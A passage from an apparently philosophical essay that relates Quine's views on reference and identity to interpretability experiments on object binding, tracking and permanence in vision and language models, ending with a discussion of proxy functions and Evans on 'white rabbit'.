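where q is a list of numbers that the receiving token computes from its own activation, k<sub>j</sub> is a list computed from token j, and d is the length of the lists. Take the sentence "The cat saw the dog and it hissed", and suppose that for "it" the score s is 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and very low for everything else. The weights are then 0.88 for "cat" and 0.12 for "dog", so "it" takes most of its information from the cat.

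The dot product in this formula measures similarity, so someone who accepted Lopes's arguments could make them about attention too. The same reply applies, because training fixes the weights that produce q and k, and those weights determine the respect in which the tokens have to match.

Attention adds connections between particular places in the input. Max-pooling discards exact position, while a transformer normally receives the position of each token along with the word. Two occurrences of "spaniel" can therefore have different activations, and a later "limping" can take its information from only one of them. This is at least the right kind of mechanism for keeping a property with the object that has it, but experiments must determine whether trained models use it that way. It still doesn't amount to re-identification, because two occurrences of "the spaniel" in a story may be about one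 dog or two, and their positions don't determine which.

### What Burge's criterion asks of a network

For a network that receives images, Burge's criterion suggests tests that need no grammar at all. Lightness is a simple case. The light that reaches a camera from a matt surface is roughly

$$L=R\times I$$

where R is the share of light the surface reflects and I is the amount of light falling on it. White paper with R = 0.9 in shade with I = 100 sends 90 units to the camera. Grey paper with R = 0.3 in sunshine with I = 300 also sends 90. A unit that only registers light will respond equally to both. A unit with lightness constancy will respond differently, because other parts of the image show where the shadow falls. It will also respond in the same way to the white paper when someone carries it into the sun, although the camera then receives 270 units.

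Perceptual constancy requires more than ignoring a difference. A system with shape constancy uses the viewing angle to work out the shape. The "pose-invariant" dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 responds to heads at many angles, but this may be because the network has discarded the angle, as max-pooling discards position. A researcher could test for constancy with pairs of scenes in which the image patch is identical and only the surroundings differ. In the lightness case, she could paint a false shadow around the grey paper. If the network uses shadows to estimate the light, it should now treat the grey paper as white.

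That mistake would be more informative than another correct answer. For Burge, a state counts as perception only if scientists need to describe it as accurate or inaccurate in order to explain what the system does. The network registered 90 units both before and after the paint went on, so that number can't explain why its response changed. The change can be explained by saying that the network took the painted patch for a shadow, and so took the paper to be lighter than it is. A sceptic could still describe the whole process as arithmetic on pixels, but she could also describe human vision as arithmetic on signals from the retina.

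A network that passed would represent the paper's shade, which is a property of an object in the world, not of the image. It might still fail the infants' test. If two identical white cups came out from behind separate screens and nothing crossed the gap between the screens, the network could report a white cup on the left and then a white cup on the right, with the correct shade and size each time, without predicting how many cups will be there when the screens come down.

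## Experiments on whether networks keep track of objects

A network can face three increasingly hard tasks: connecting the features of one object within a single scene, telling apart two objects that look exactly alike, and recognising an individual that has been out of sight. Appearance alone is often enough for the easier tasks, so it matters in each experiment how well a system would do if it matched only appearance.

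### Which parts of a picture belong together

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes an activation for each one. To represent a dog as one object, it would have to represent that a patch of ear and a patch of tail belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to look for such a representation in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* Each probe takes the activations of two patches and estimates the probability that the patches come from the same object, a relation the paper calls IsSameObject. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined the objects.

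The probe that worked best computes

$$p=\sigma\big(x^{\top}Wy+b\big)$$

where W is a square table of weights, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. It is called quadratic because it multiplies numbers from one activation by numbers from the other. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers from the two patches, did much worse.

For example, suppose every patch of dog A has the activation (1, 0) and every patch of dog B has (0, 1). A linear probe with weights (w₁, w₂) gives 2w₁ for two patches of A, 2w₂ for two patches of B, and w₁ + w₂ for a mixed pair. The mixed score is the average of the other two, so it can't be lower than both. Multiplying the two activations entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 for two patches of the same dog and 0 for a mixed pair. Attention also multiplies pairs of activations, so later layers could use a relation stored in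 this form.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The table compares networks of similar size and design that differ mainly in their training.

| Network | What training rewarded | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Consistent outputs for different views of one image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Naming the main object | 84.2% |
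| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in missing patches | 76.3% |

The best probe makes nearly two thirds fewer errors than always answering "different". The masked autoencoder's low score suggests that a transformer's design doesn't produce this grouping without the right kind of training.

Appearance could account for much of these scores, since two patches of brown fur are probably from the same dog. A rule that grouped two patches whenever their activations were close enough reached 77.2 per cent. Li and colleagues also trained a probe to predict each patch's class, such as dog or chair, and then compare the classes. The quadratic probe did better than this class-based probe from the middle layers onwards, and they infer that the network represents individual objects as well as classes. The result shows that the activations contain more than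 class labels, but the extra information could be about texture or position.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers isolated the part of each activation that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained simple classifiers on the altered activations. The score for outlining each object separately fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and the score for labelling regions by class fell from 44.1 to 39.2. DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced that part in each patch with its average across the patches of the same object, the score for outlining separate objects rose to 37.0.

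The larger relative loss on separate objects is what we would expect if the shuffled part carries binding. But shuffling also mixes up whatever else that part contains, so the natural control is to shuffle a random part of the same size. The improvement is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose which patches to average using human outlines, which supplied part of the answer. They acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

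### How far the grouping reaches

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used the same kind of probe to ask whether it links any two patches of an object or mainly neighbouring ones. For two patches of the same object, the probability that the probe groups them falls with the distance d between them, roughly as

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

Here c is a floor that remains at any distance, a is the height above the floor at zero distance, and λ is the distance over which that height shrinks to 37 per cent of its starting value. On COCO, another collection of outlined photographs, DINOv3 had λ ≈ 5.5 patches and c ≈ 0.43. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. CLIP had λ ≈ 7.6 and c ≈ 0.42. The masked autoencoder had almost no signal to measure.

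The decay appeared with three kinds of probe and in objects of every size, though the exact value of λ depended on the probe and on how Singal grouped the distances. With a floor of 0.43, the probe is slightly biased towards classifying two distant patches of one object as belonging to different objects.

Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5 per cent for objects of two to four patches to 61.6 per cent for objects of 64 patches or more. The patches of the smallest objects are all close together, so a probe that grouped any two neighbours would do just as well on them.

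The probe was also worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two dogs, than a dog and a chair. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and it stayed near 13 when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or objects of similar size. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches.

A classifier that used only the similarity of the activations had a gap of about 5 or 6 points. Singal concludes that the rest is due to the binding signal rather than resemblance. But many pairs of different objects also differ in class, so the trained probe could also have learned to use class as a cue. It would then do badly on two dogs even if the network distinguished them.

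Some of the results support the view that the network tracks objects rather than patches of similar stuff. The probe grouped a part such as a handle with the rest of its mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug, although a handle and a mug's side can look different. The probe did no worse on partly covered objects than on others once Singal matched them for size. Li and colleagues show a picture of overlapping deer in which the probe groups separated regions of the same animal.

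Together, the two studies make it likely that these networks represent which nearby patches belong together, based on the patches' position and class as well as their appearance. This grouping goes beyond a list of features for the whole picture, and it is the kind that Quine's white cat example requires. It is weaker than representing a whole object, because the networks would partly split a large dog and partly merge two small dogs side by side.

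### When several objects share features

Researchers can see what happens when binding fails by asking vision-language models about images. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed Qwen2-VL a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. With nine objects, it was 99 per cent accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and 89 per cent accurate when the objects shared three colours and three shapes. With 16 objects, it was 79 per cent accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and 59 per cent accurate when the objects shared colours and shapes.

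A system that only listed features would do badly here when features repeat. If the picture contains a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, and the caption omits the blue circle, the list "red, blue, square, circle" doesn't show which object is missing.

Assouel and colleagues found that the model solves the task in two steps. Around layer 19, its activation mainly represents the missing object's position, regardless of the object's colour and shape. Later layers use that position to retrieve the object's features. To test this, they asked the model for the colour of a particular shape and intervened on the keys, the vectors that attention compares with a query to determine how much information to take from each position. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap two objects' positions in the keys, leaving the picture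 unchanged. When they intervened in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

They also traced some of the errors to this mechanism. The representation of position was weaker when objects shared features. Replacing that representation with an average from pictures with distinct objects raised accuracy from 89 to 94 per cent on the smaller grid and from 59 to 70 per cent on the larger one, recovering about half the loss.

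These interventions are much stronger evidence of binding than a probe's accuracy. But the model's index stands for a place, which works for a still picture because each object stays where it is. If two identical red squares swapped places between one picture and the next, the index would not show the swap.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that vision and vision-language models perform markedly worse when objects crowd together or share features. It measures binding as the information a representation carries about which objects, out of all possible ones, are present. By this measure, a list of features that fits four equally likely scenes is two bits short of identifying which objects are present.

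Sometimes a network encodes which features belong together, but the information is hard to use. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) examines models that, like CLIP, place images and captions in one space. Linear probes can recover which features go together from an image alone, but the models often fail to match images to captions. The study attributes this to the complicated way they combine features. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) trained models to point at objects one at a time by writing out coordinates, which eliminated binding errors in their tasks.

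### Who loves pie?

Text raises the same problem. After reading "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a language model has to connect pie with Ann, not Pete. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models do this by adding patterns called binding IDs to the activations of "Ann" and "pie" to mark them as a pair. Editing these patterns made models swap two people's attributes. Later work suggested that the pattern mainly records order, so it marks Ann as the second person.

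Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order is only part of the explanation. They gave a model pairs of texts that say what each of several people loves and end with a question. The table shows one pair, with the people in the order in which the text mentions them:

| Text | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim text | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | What does Tim love? |
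| Ann text | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on both and copied the activation at the last token of the Ann question into the run on the Tim question. The altered model's answer shows what the activation contained. If it represented "the person in second place", the answer is jam. If it represented "Ann", the answer is ale, which Ann loves in the Tim text. If it pointed directly to the pie, the answer is pie. If copying it had no effect, the answer is tea.

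All three mechanisms appeared in each of nine models, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20, order alone explained the model's answers near the beginning and end, but only about 20 per cent of its behaviour in the middle, where it relied mainly on the name and the direct pointer. A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the altered model's answers with a similarity of 0.95, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly.

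The activation that seemed to hold a direct pointer could have held the answer itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the Ann text so that Ann loves cod, a word missing from the Tim text. Copying the activation then did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. So the earlier activation pointed to something in the text, and without a matching word the model had nothing to retrieve.

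Real texts usually say several things about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave two models passages such as one where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They found a small set of directions in the activations along which the place names form a grid, with one axis for the person and the other for the relation. "Berlin" is in the cell for the second person and second relation.

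They then moved the activation for "Berlin" around this grid. The model favoured Berlin most strongly as the answer to where Jose lives when the activation was in its original cell, and less strongly as the activation moved away. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. This control makes it much more likely that the model uses the grid.

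An index shared by "was born in Austin" and "lives in Berlin" plays part of the role of Quine's variable, because it attaches both descriptions to one person whatever the descriptions are. But the people in the *Mixing Mechanisms* lists all have different names, and a name is the closest thing in text to a distinctive look. A harder test would include two people called Ann, one who loves pie and another who loves jam, and refer to one of them a page later as "the Ann who had been to the dentist". The name would no longer distinguish them, and their order would help only if the model had attached the dentist visit to the right Ann.

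### Identical cars and identical cups

Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 on a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe mostly kept the identical cars apart. In later layers it increasingly grouped them together, and by the last layer it classified many pairs of patches from the two cars as belonging to the same object. The later layers also held less information about each patch's position.

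The two cars looked the same, so the network could only have told them apart by using their positions. The researchers prove that if two patches are identical and receive the same position signal, attention gives them identical outputs. The network therefore distinguished a car in one place from a car in another, but a still picture cannot show whether it would keep track of either car if it moved.

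A moving object remains the same object while its location changes. In *PathTracker*, a challenge described in *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (2021), a viewer has to follow one dot among others that can be told apart only by their paths. People did this easily and did far better than the machines on long videos. The study's proposed solution is a recurrent network, which carries a state from frame to frame.

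In the shell game, a more familiar version, a ball goes under one of three identical cups, someone swaps the cups, and the viewer has to say where the ball is. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) first looked at an older test that included real recordings of the game. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 80 per cent on these recordings, but in some of them the cups were transparent or looked different. On the 65 recordings with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31 per cent, which is about chance.

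They then generated 100 videos, half with cups and half with face-down cards, each with three identical objects and five swaps. Every model they tested scored near 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Most did almost perfectly when nothing moved, because they only had to remember where the ball went in, but a single swap caused a large drop in accuracy.

The task is hard for a transformer because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left with middle and then middle with right puts it on the right. The same swaps in the opposite order put it in the middle. A viewer has to update the ball's position after each swap, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers to do this in before it answers. Liu and Lee prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the general problem in a single step when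 there are five or more lookalikes and no limit on the length of the video. If each cup had its own colour, the viewer could ignore the swaps and look for the right colour.

Models that write out intermediate steps can avoid this limit, and by November the best ones did well on short games. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with their own model in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*.

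| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, answering directly | 32% | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with written reasoning | 96% | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with written reasoning | 84% | 78% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the task | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM, trained on the task | 100% | 91% | 99% |

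In the shell column, each swap is a separate still image, so the model doesn't have to follow continuous motion. The two models at the bottom had the same training examples and answered with one token. RecurrentVLM differs only in that each attention layer can use its own earlier output, so it can update a stored position every time new frames arrive.

In the ordinary model, probes detected the ball's position one attention layer later for about every two additional swaps, so the model ran out of layers after about ten swaps. In RecurrentVLM, probes could detect the position after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps.

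Ye and colleagues then paused one game and copied in the stored state from another. The model's later answers matched the other game 98 per cent of the time. Copying only the part of that state from the latest frames changed 83 per cent of answers. This is good evidence that the model relies on a running record of where the ball is.

To succeed at the shell game, a model has to link a past event, the ball going under a cup, to one of three cups that look the same. A detector for cups or balls can't do that. But the cups stay in view, so the model can follow them from moment to moment. The stored state can also be used to answer only one question, where the ball is now. On a test of general video understanding, adding the recurrence lowered accuracy at judging the order of events by 7.7 points. The researchers conclude that the model keeps the latest state at the expense of earlier details,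 and someone working out whether a penny is the one from last week needs those details.

A system can also keep track of objects without any unit in its language model needing to, because a separate program can do the tracking. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) describes a system that calls a program to distinguish identical objects by their paths and number them for the language model. The system solved the five-swap cup games and 83 per cent of those with 16 swaps.

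### What video models keep of a hidden object

Experiments with hidden objects test whether a network represents something it can't currently see. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied V-JEPA 2, a video model. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into activations, and its predictor estimates the activations for the missing parts. The researchers hid the strip along which a ball was moving and compared the predictor's estimate for that strip with the encoder's activations for two complete videos, one in which the ball was still there and one in which it had vanished.

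Their measure is

$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat z-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert-\lVert\hat z-z_{\text{present}}\rVert}{\lVert z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert}$$

where ẑ is the prediction and the two z's are the activations for the two videos. If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the video with the ball. Just after the ball disappeared, this was true in 92 per cent of 60 scenes for one version of the model. About 0.3 seconds later, it was true in none.

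The average e fell only from 0.014 to −0.030, while scenes that had never contained a ball gave −0.094, so the model kept a weak trace of the ball. The result also depended on how much of the picture was hidden. With 90 per cent of the surroundings also hidden, as in the model's training, this version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. The model did better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared, predicting it in 41 per cent of scenes on average, but copying the last visible frame would have given 97 or 98 per cent.

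The failure was mostly in the predictor. When a box closed over the ball, a probe could read for the full 3.5 seconds of the test, from the encoder's activations, that the ball was inside. Half a second after the box closed, the same probe found the ball in only 2 per cent of the predictor's outputs. Probing only the encoder would have suggested that the model keeps track of hidden balls.

Another model, Cosmos, shows why the choice of control matters. When a ball was in a moving box, Cosmos gave a higher probability to finding it there than to finding one in a box that had never contained a ball. This difference alone doesn't show that Cosmos remembered where the ball was, because it gave much the same probability when the ball had left the scene just as the box closed. The model apparently predicted a ball somewhere because one had recently appeared. It passed the stricter comparison, between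 a ball in the box and one that had left, only when the box stayed still.

Xie and Alanwar then trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes with balls in boxes. It went from predicting the ball in at most 17 per cent of scenes to predicting it in all of them, and it rarely predicted a ball in boxes that had never held one. Its score on a standard test of intuitive physics also rose, from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. But similar training without boxes raised that score to about 94 per cent, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned about hidden objects. The trained model also kept predicting a ball for a while after later frames showed the place was empty.

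Even perfect performance on this test would not show that a model re-identifies the ball. There is only one ball, so a model could pass by representing that there is still ball in the box. Such a model would make the same prediction if someone had exchanged the ball for another just like it.

Video generators also have trouble with things that go out of sight. *World Observer* (2026) reports that when something leaves the picture and should return, existing models may lose it, freeze its motion or bring back an "impostor". People notice an impostor because it looks different, so a perfect copy would count as a success. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the videos that 14 models produced for 150 kinds of scene. In one kind, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. This tests more than memory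 for places, but the viewer can still use the marks to tell the boxes apart. Because the comparisons only rank the models, they don't show how often any model kept the right object in the right box.

Some networks reserve a separate set of numbers, called a "slot", for each object. *iSEE* (2026) tests whether an object that is hidden and then reappears is still held in the same slot. This comes closer to testing for "the same one again", because the network has to reuse that object's slot. But if there is only one object of its kind, the network could find the right slot by matching the object's appearance.

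Wildlife photographs can show the same animal again after a long absence. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can tell if two photographs show the same animal. The hard pairs are either different animals that look very similar overall or the same animal looking as different as possible. A model that relied on overall resemblance would get these wrong. But a zebra's stripes are part of its appearance, so a model that used them would be doing what Quine's dog does when it recognises its owner by smell.

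### A test with twins and a long absence

Quine's remark about screens implies that an infant could expect a briefly hidden thing to come out again without representing a lasting object. To rule that out, a test must hide things for too long for their absence to count as part of the present. It must also use identical objects, and the correct answer must depend only on what happened before they disappeared.

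The kennel test with two lookalike spaniels can meet these requirements with a few changes. A keeper gives one spaniel its dose, which leaves no visible trace. The dogs leave through left and right doors at the back. Closed passages connect these to two doors at the front, and the network has already been shown whether the passages run straight or cross over. After a delay, one spaniel comes in at the front, and the network must indicate whether this dog has had its dose.

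The table gives the answers when the dog returns on the left. They are reversed when it returns on the right.

| Dosed dog left by | Passages | Has the returning dog had its dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | Straight | Yes |
| Left door | Crossed | No |
| Right door | Straight | No |
| Right door | Crossed | Yes |

If all eight combinations are equally common, a network that ignores any one of the three facts will be right half the time, so a simple rule such as "the dog on the left is the dosed one" does no better than guessing. Looking more carefully at the dog won't help either, because the last part of the video can be identical, pixel for pixel, in a "yes" case and a "no" case. With 200 videos, a network that guesses would score between 43 and 57 per cent about 95 times in a hundred.

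The researcher should vary the delay, perhaps from one second to 15 minutes, because Quine doesn't say how long the present lasts. A transformer may keep every earlier frame in its input, so it can still use the frames from the moment of the dose even when the dogs are absent from the scene. In that case, the experiment tests whether the network can connect the two events. To test whether it carries a record forward, the researcher would have to remove the early frames during the delay.

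Some trials should have no determinate answer. If the viewer has seen an open gate between the passages, the dogs may have changed places, and the network should give a probability near a half. Its answer should change if a later clip shows that the gate was locked. Quine emphasised that a person can understand the question of whether it is the same ball without knowing the answer, and this pattern of responses would be evidence that the network can do the same.

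Researchers can learn more by intervening on the network during the delay than from its answers alone. The researcher makes two videos that differ only in which spaniel gets the dose. While the room is empty, she copies the network's stored state from its run on one video into its run on the other. If the state carries the relevant history, the answer should flip. She could also tell the network that the dosed dog is called Rex and has a sore paw. If editing one link between that dog and a door changes the answers about the dose, the name and the paw together, the network probably stores the facts in a single record for the dog. If each answer needs its own edit, the network more likely stores separate information about what to expect at each door.

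A network might pass the test by writing "the dosed dog went left, and the passages cross". This would still be evidence that it keeps track of objects, since Quine thought people also identify pennies by reasoning about where the pennies have been. But the evidence would be about the model together with its notes, and would not justify labelling any particular unit "same dog".

No published experiment seems to have combined all three requirements. The closest ones each leave something out.

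| Experiment | Identical duplicates | Earlier events alone decide | Long absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cars (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No, position is enough | No |
| Shell games (Liu and Lee; Ye and colleagues) | Yes, the cups | Yes | Only for the ball, since the cups stay in view |
| Ball in a box (Xie and Alanwar) | No | Yes, for whether a ball is there | No, at most about 3.5 seconds |
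| Pairs of animal photographs (*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*) | No, markings differ | No | Often |

The shell game would need the fewest changes. After the last swap, the cups could go into a tunnel whose layout was shown earlier, and one cup could come out several minutes later. The model would have to predict whether the ball is under it.

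## Whether internal evidence can settle what a network refers to

On Quine's account of how a speaker comes to talk about objects, a network that passed the test with the twin spaniels would be doing much of what pronouns do. But Quine also held that even a system that refers to objects does not determine which objects they are.

### Gavagai

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes "Lo, a rabbit". Quine does not object to this as a translation of the whole utterance, because speakers accept the two sentences in the same circumstances, but he doubts that the linguist can learn from it what "gavagai" applies to as a noun.

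The noun might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (a stage is all there is of a rabbit at one instant), or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its stages and parts, and anyone who points at one also points at the others.

The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If people say yes, she seems to have ruled out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai", since an ear isn't a foot. But that depends on how she translates the local expression for "is the same as". If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", yes is also the right answer when "gavagai" means "rabbit part". The answers fit both translations of "gavagai", as long as she adjusts her translation of the other expression to match.

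Quine gives a real example from Japanese. To count five oxen, a speaker uses a numeral, a noun and a classifier, which here is a word used for counting animals. If a grammarian attaches the classifier to the numeral, the noun applies to each ox. If the grammarian attaches it to the noun instead, the noun works like "cattle" and needs the classifier to make "head of cattle". Either way, the whole phrase translates as "five oxen".

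### Proxy functions

The gavagai example depends on things that are always found together. Quine's argument from proxy functions has no such limit. A proxy function f pairs each object in the domain with one object, its proxy, so that no two objects share a proxy and every object is the proxy of something. The interpreter then reassigns all the words at once. If ref(n) is the object a name n refers to, and ext(P) is the set of objects that a predicate P is true of, the new assignments are

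$$\text{ref}'(n)=f(\text{ref}(n)),\qquad \text{ext}'(P)=\{f(x):x\in\text{ext}(P)\}$$

Words for relations, such as "chases", get the corresponding pairs of proxies. A simple sentence is true if the object is in the set, and this doesn't change:

$$\text{ref}(n)\in\text{ext}(P)\;\Leftrightarrow\;\text{ref}'(n)\in\text{ext}'(P)$$

Take a world with only three objects: a rabbit called Flopsy, a dog called Rex and a carrot. Let f send Flopsy to Rex, Rex to the carrot, and the carrot to Flopsy.

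| Word | Usual assignment | After reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Flopsy" | Flopsy | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the carrot |
| "the carrot" | the carrot | Flopsy |
| "rabbit" | Flopsy | Rex |
| "animal" | Flopsy, Rex | Rex, the carrot |
| "chases" | Rex chases Flopsy | the pair (the carrot, Rex) |

The sentences come out as follows:

| Sentence | Usual assignment | After reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Flopsy is a rabbit" | True | True, since Rex is among the "rabbits" |
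| "Rex is a rabbit" | False | False, since the carrot isn't |
| "Rex chases Flopsy" | True | True, since the pair (the carrot, Rex) is listed |
| "Flopsy chases Rex" | False | False, since the pair (Rex, the carrot) isn't |
| "Every rabbit is an animal" | True | True, since Rex is among the "animals" |
| "Exactly two things are animals" | True | True |

Every sentence in the language, however long, keeps its truth value. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts. "Something" still ranges over the same three objects, and sentences with "is identical to" keep their truth values because f never sends two objects to one. Three objects allow six such functions, including the one that maps each object to itself, and ten objects allow 3,628,800. Hilary Putnam later extended the result to every possible situation, with an interpretation on which "A cat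 is on a mat" is about cherries and trees.

The interpreter's reassignment is consistent with the fact that people say "Flopsy" when they are looking at Flopsy, not at Rex. At such moments they accept the sentence "Flopsy is in view", and the interpreter has also reassigned "in view" so that it is true of the proxies of whatever is in view. The same light in the eye still prompts the same sentence.

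In Quine's own, stranger examples, "Tabitha" could refer to a cat, to the whole universe apart from the cat, or to the set whose only member is the cat. He called swapping cats for sets gratuitous, but argued that no evidence would count against it, because objects matter to a theory only through how they connect its sentences.

### What looking inside can change

Quine's linguist has only behaviour as evidence, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every activation and weight. This access helps her reduce one kind of freedom in interpretation but not another.

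Take the invented probe again, with the activation h = (1.5, 0.5) for the spaniel sentence and the dog direction w = (2, −1), which give w·h = 2.5. Someone could recode the layer by multiplying every activation by an invertible table of numbers, A, and adjusting the next layer's weights to undo it:

$$h'=Ah,\qquad w'^{\top}=w^{\top}A^{-1},\qquad w'^{\top}h'=w^{\top}A^{-1}Ah=w^{\top}h$$

If A adds the second number to the first, the activation becomes (2, 0.5) and the direction becomes (2, −3). The dot product is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, as before. The recoded network gives the same output as the original for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but a researcher who records the activations can do so at once. Recoding changes the vehicle and leaves the content alone. (Not every recoding can be undone. If the layer goes on to set negative numbers to zero, mixing the neurons beforehand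 usually changes the result, while merely reordering them doesn't.)

A proxy function does the opposite. It leaves the activations, weights and outputs as they are, and changes only what they are supposed to stand for. If c is the rule that assigns a content to each state, the two changes are

$$\text{recoding: } h\to Ah,\;\; c\to c\circ A^{-1}\qquad\qquad \text{proxy function: } h\to h,\;\; c\to f\circ c$$

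where ∘ means applying the rule on the right before the one on the left.

Internal evidence can reduce the freedom to recode, because the researcher can measure which code a network uses and intervene to see which directions its later layers respond to. Dividing that code into features is a further problem, as the trouble with non-canonical features showed. But no measurement of the network can remove the freedom to reassign, because a proxy function changes nothing the researcher measures. Adding information about the inputs doesn't help by itself. A one-to-one relabelling of the things in the world leaves mutual information unchanged, just as a relabelling of the network's states does, so a state carries as much information about the proxies as about the original objects. In the gavagai case, a probe that detects rabbits with 95 per cent accuracy also detects undetached rabbit parts with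 95 per cent accuracy, because the two are always present together.

A researcher might look for other units that stand for "part" or "undetached", and check whether they are active along with the rabbit unit. If they stay inactive, the network probably doesn't group rabbits with handles and wheels, but this doesn't settle what the rabbit unit refers to. A speaker who meant rabbit parts would not have to think "part" every time, just as people who mean whole rabbits don't have to think "whole". A proxy function would also reassign what the "part" unit refers to, along with all the others.

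David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls two versions of the interpreter's task from the 1970s. Donald Davidson gave the interpreter only a person's behaviour. David Lewis gave her all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked her to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Like a researcher with full access to a network, Lewis's interpreter has all the physical facts but still needs principles for deciding which interpretation of them is right. The main replies to Quine propose some.

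### Evans on white rabbits

*The Price of Inscrutability* separates two assumptions behind arguments of this kind. The first is that the evidence for an interpretation concerns whole sentences. The second is that only fit with the evidence matters, so if two interpretations fit equally well, nothing makes one correct rather than the other. One can resist the conclusion by requiring an interpretation to do more than fit the evidence, or by finding sentences that the rival interpretation gets wrong.

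Gareth Evans looked for such sentences in *Identity and predication* (1975). Robert Williams sets out the difficulty in *Gavagai again* (2007). Suppose "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. It is then unclear what "white" applies to, because speakers call an all-white rabbit a white rabbit but don't say this of a brown rabbit with one white foot.

- If it applies to white things, the foot is both white and a rabbit part, so the brown rabbit counts as a white rabbit.
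- If it applies to parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right, but there are no white houses.
- If it applies to parts of white things, a toe qualifies because it is part of a white foot, and the brown rabbit counts again.

According to Williams, the defender of parts can avoid the problem by letting "white" depend on the noun it goes with. Next to "rabbit", a part counts as white if it and all the other parts of the same rabbit together have a white surface. Next to "ear", only the parts of that ear matter. A case from Jerry Fodor is harder. Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, but the tip of a rabbit's ear is an undetached part of both. "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" therefore comes out true if the standard can change mid-sentence, and Williams finds no good reason why it couldn't.

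Interpreting "rabbit" as referring to rabbit stages works better. On this interpretation, "This rabbit was running" is true if an earlier stage of the same rabbit was running. A hutch with one rabbit in it all Tuesday contains endlessly many stages, but the interpreter can still get the right count by treating stages of the same rabbit as one rabbit. Williams concludes that interpretations in terms of lasting rabbits and in terms of stages predict the same verdicts from speakers in all but far-fetched contexts.

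Evans also held that a predicate should apply to objects whose boundaries its users are sensitive to, and internal evidence can help show this sensitivity. Suppose a vision network represents a rabbit as white only after combining the colours of its patches, and it groups the patches by the rabbit's outline. The outline then affects what the network does in a way that the edges of the rabbit's foot do not. Someone who thinks the network refers to rabbit parts can describe the grouping as a search for parts that go together, but she needs the rabbit's outline to specify which parts those are. This is a good reason to interpret the network as referring to rabbits rather than parts, although it relies on a preference for the simpler description as well as on the measurement. Internal evidence gives no similar reason to prefer whole animals to their temporal stages. A network's stored record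 of a dosed dog could equally be what links one dog stage to later ones, so even the twin test is compatible with both interpretations.

### Causes and natural properties

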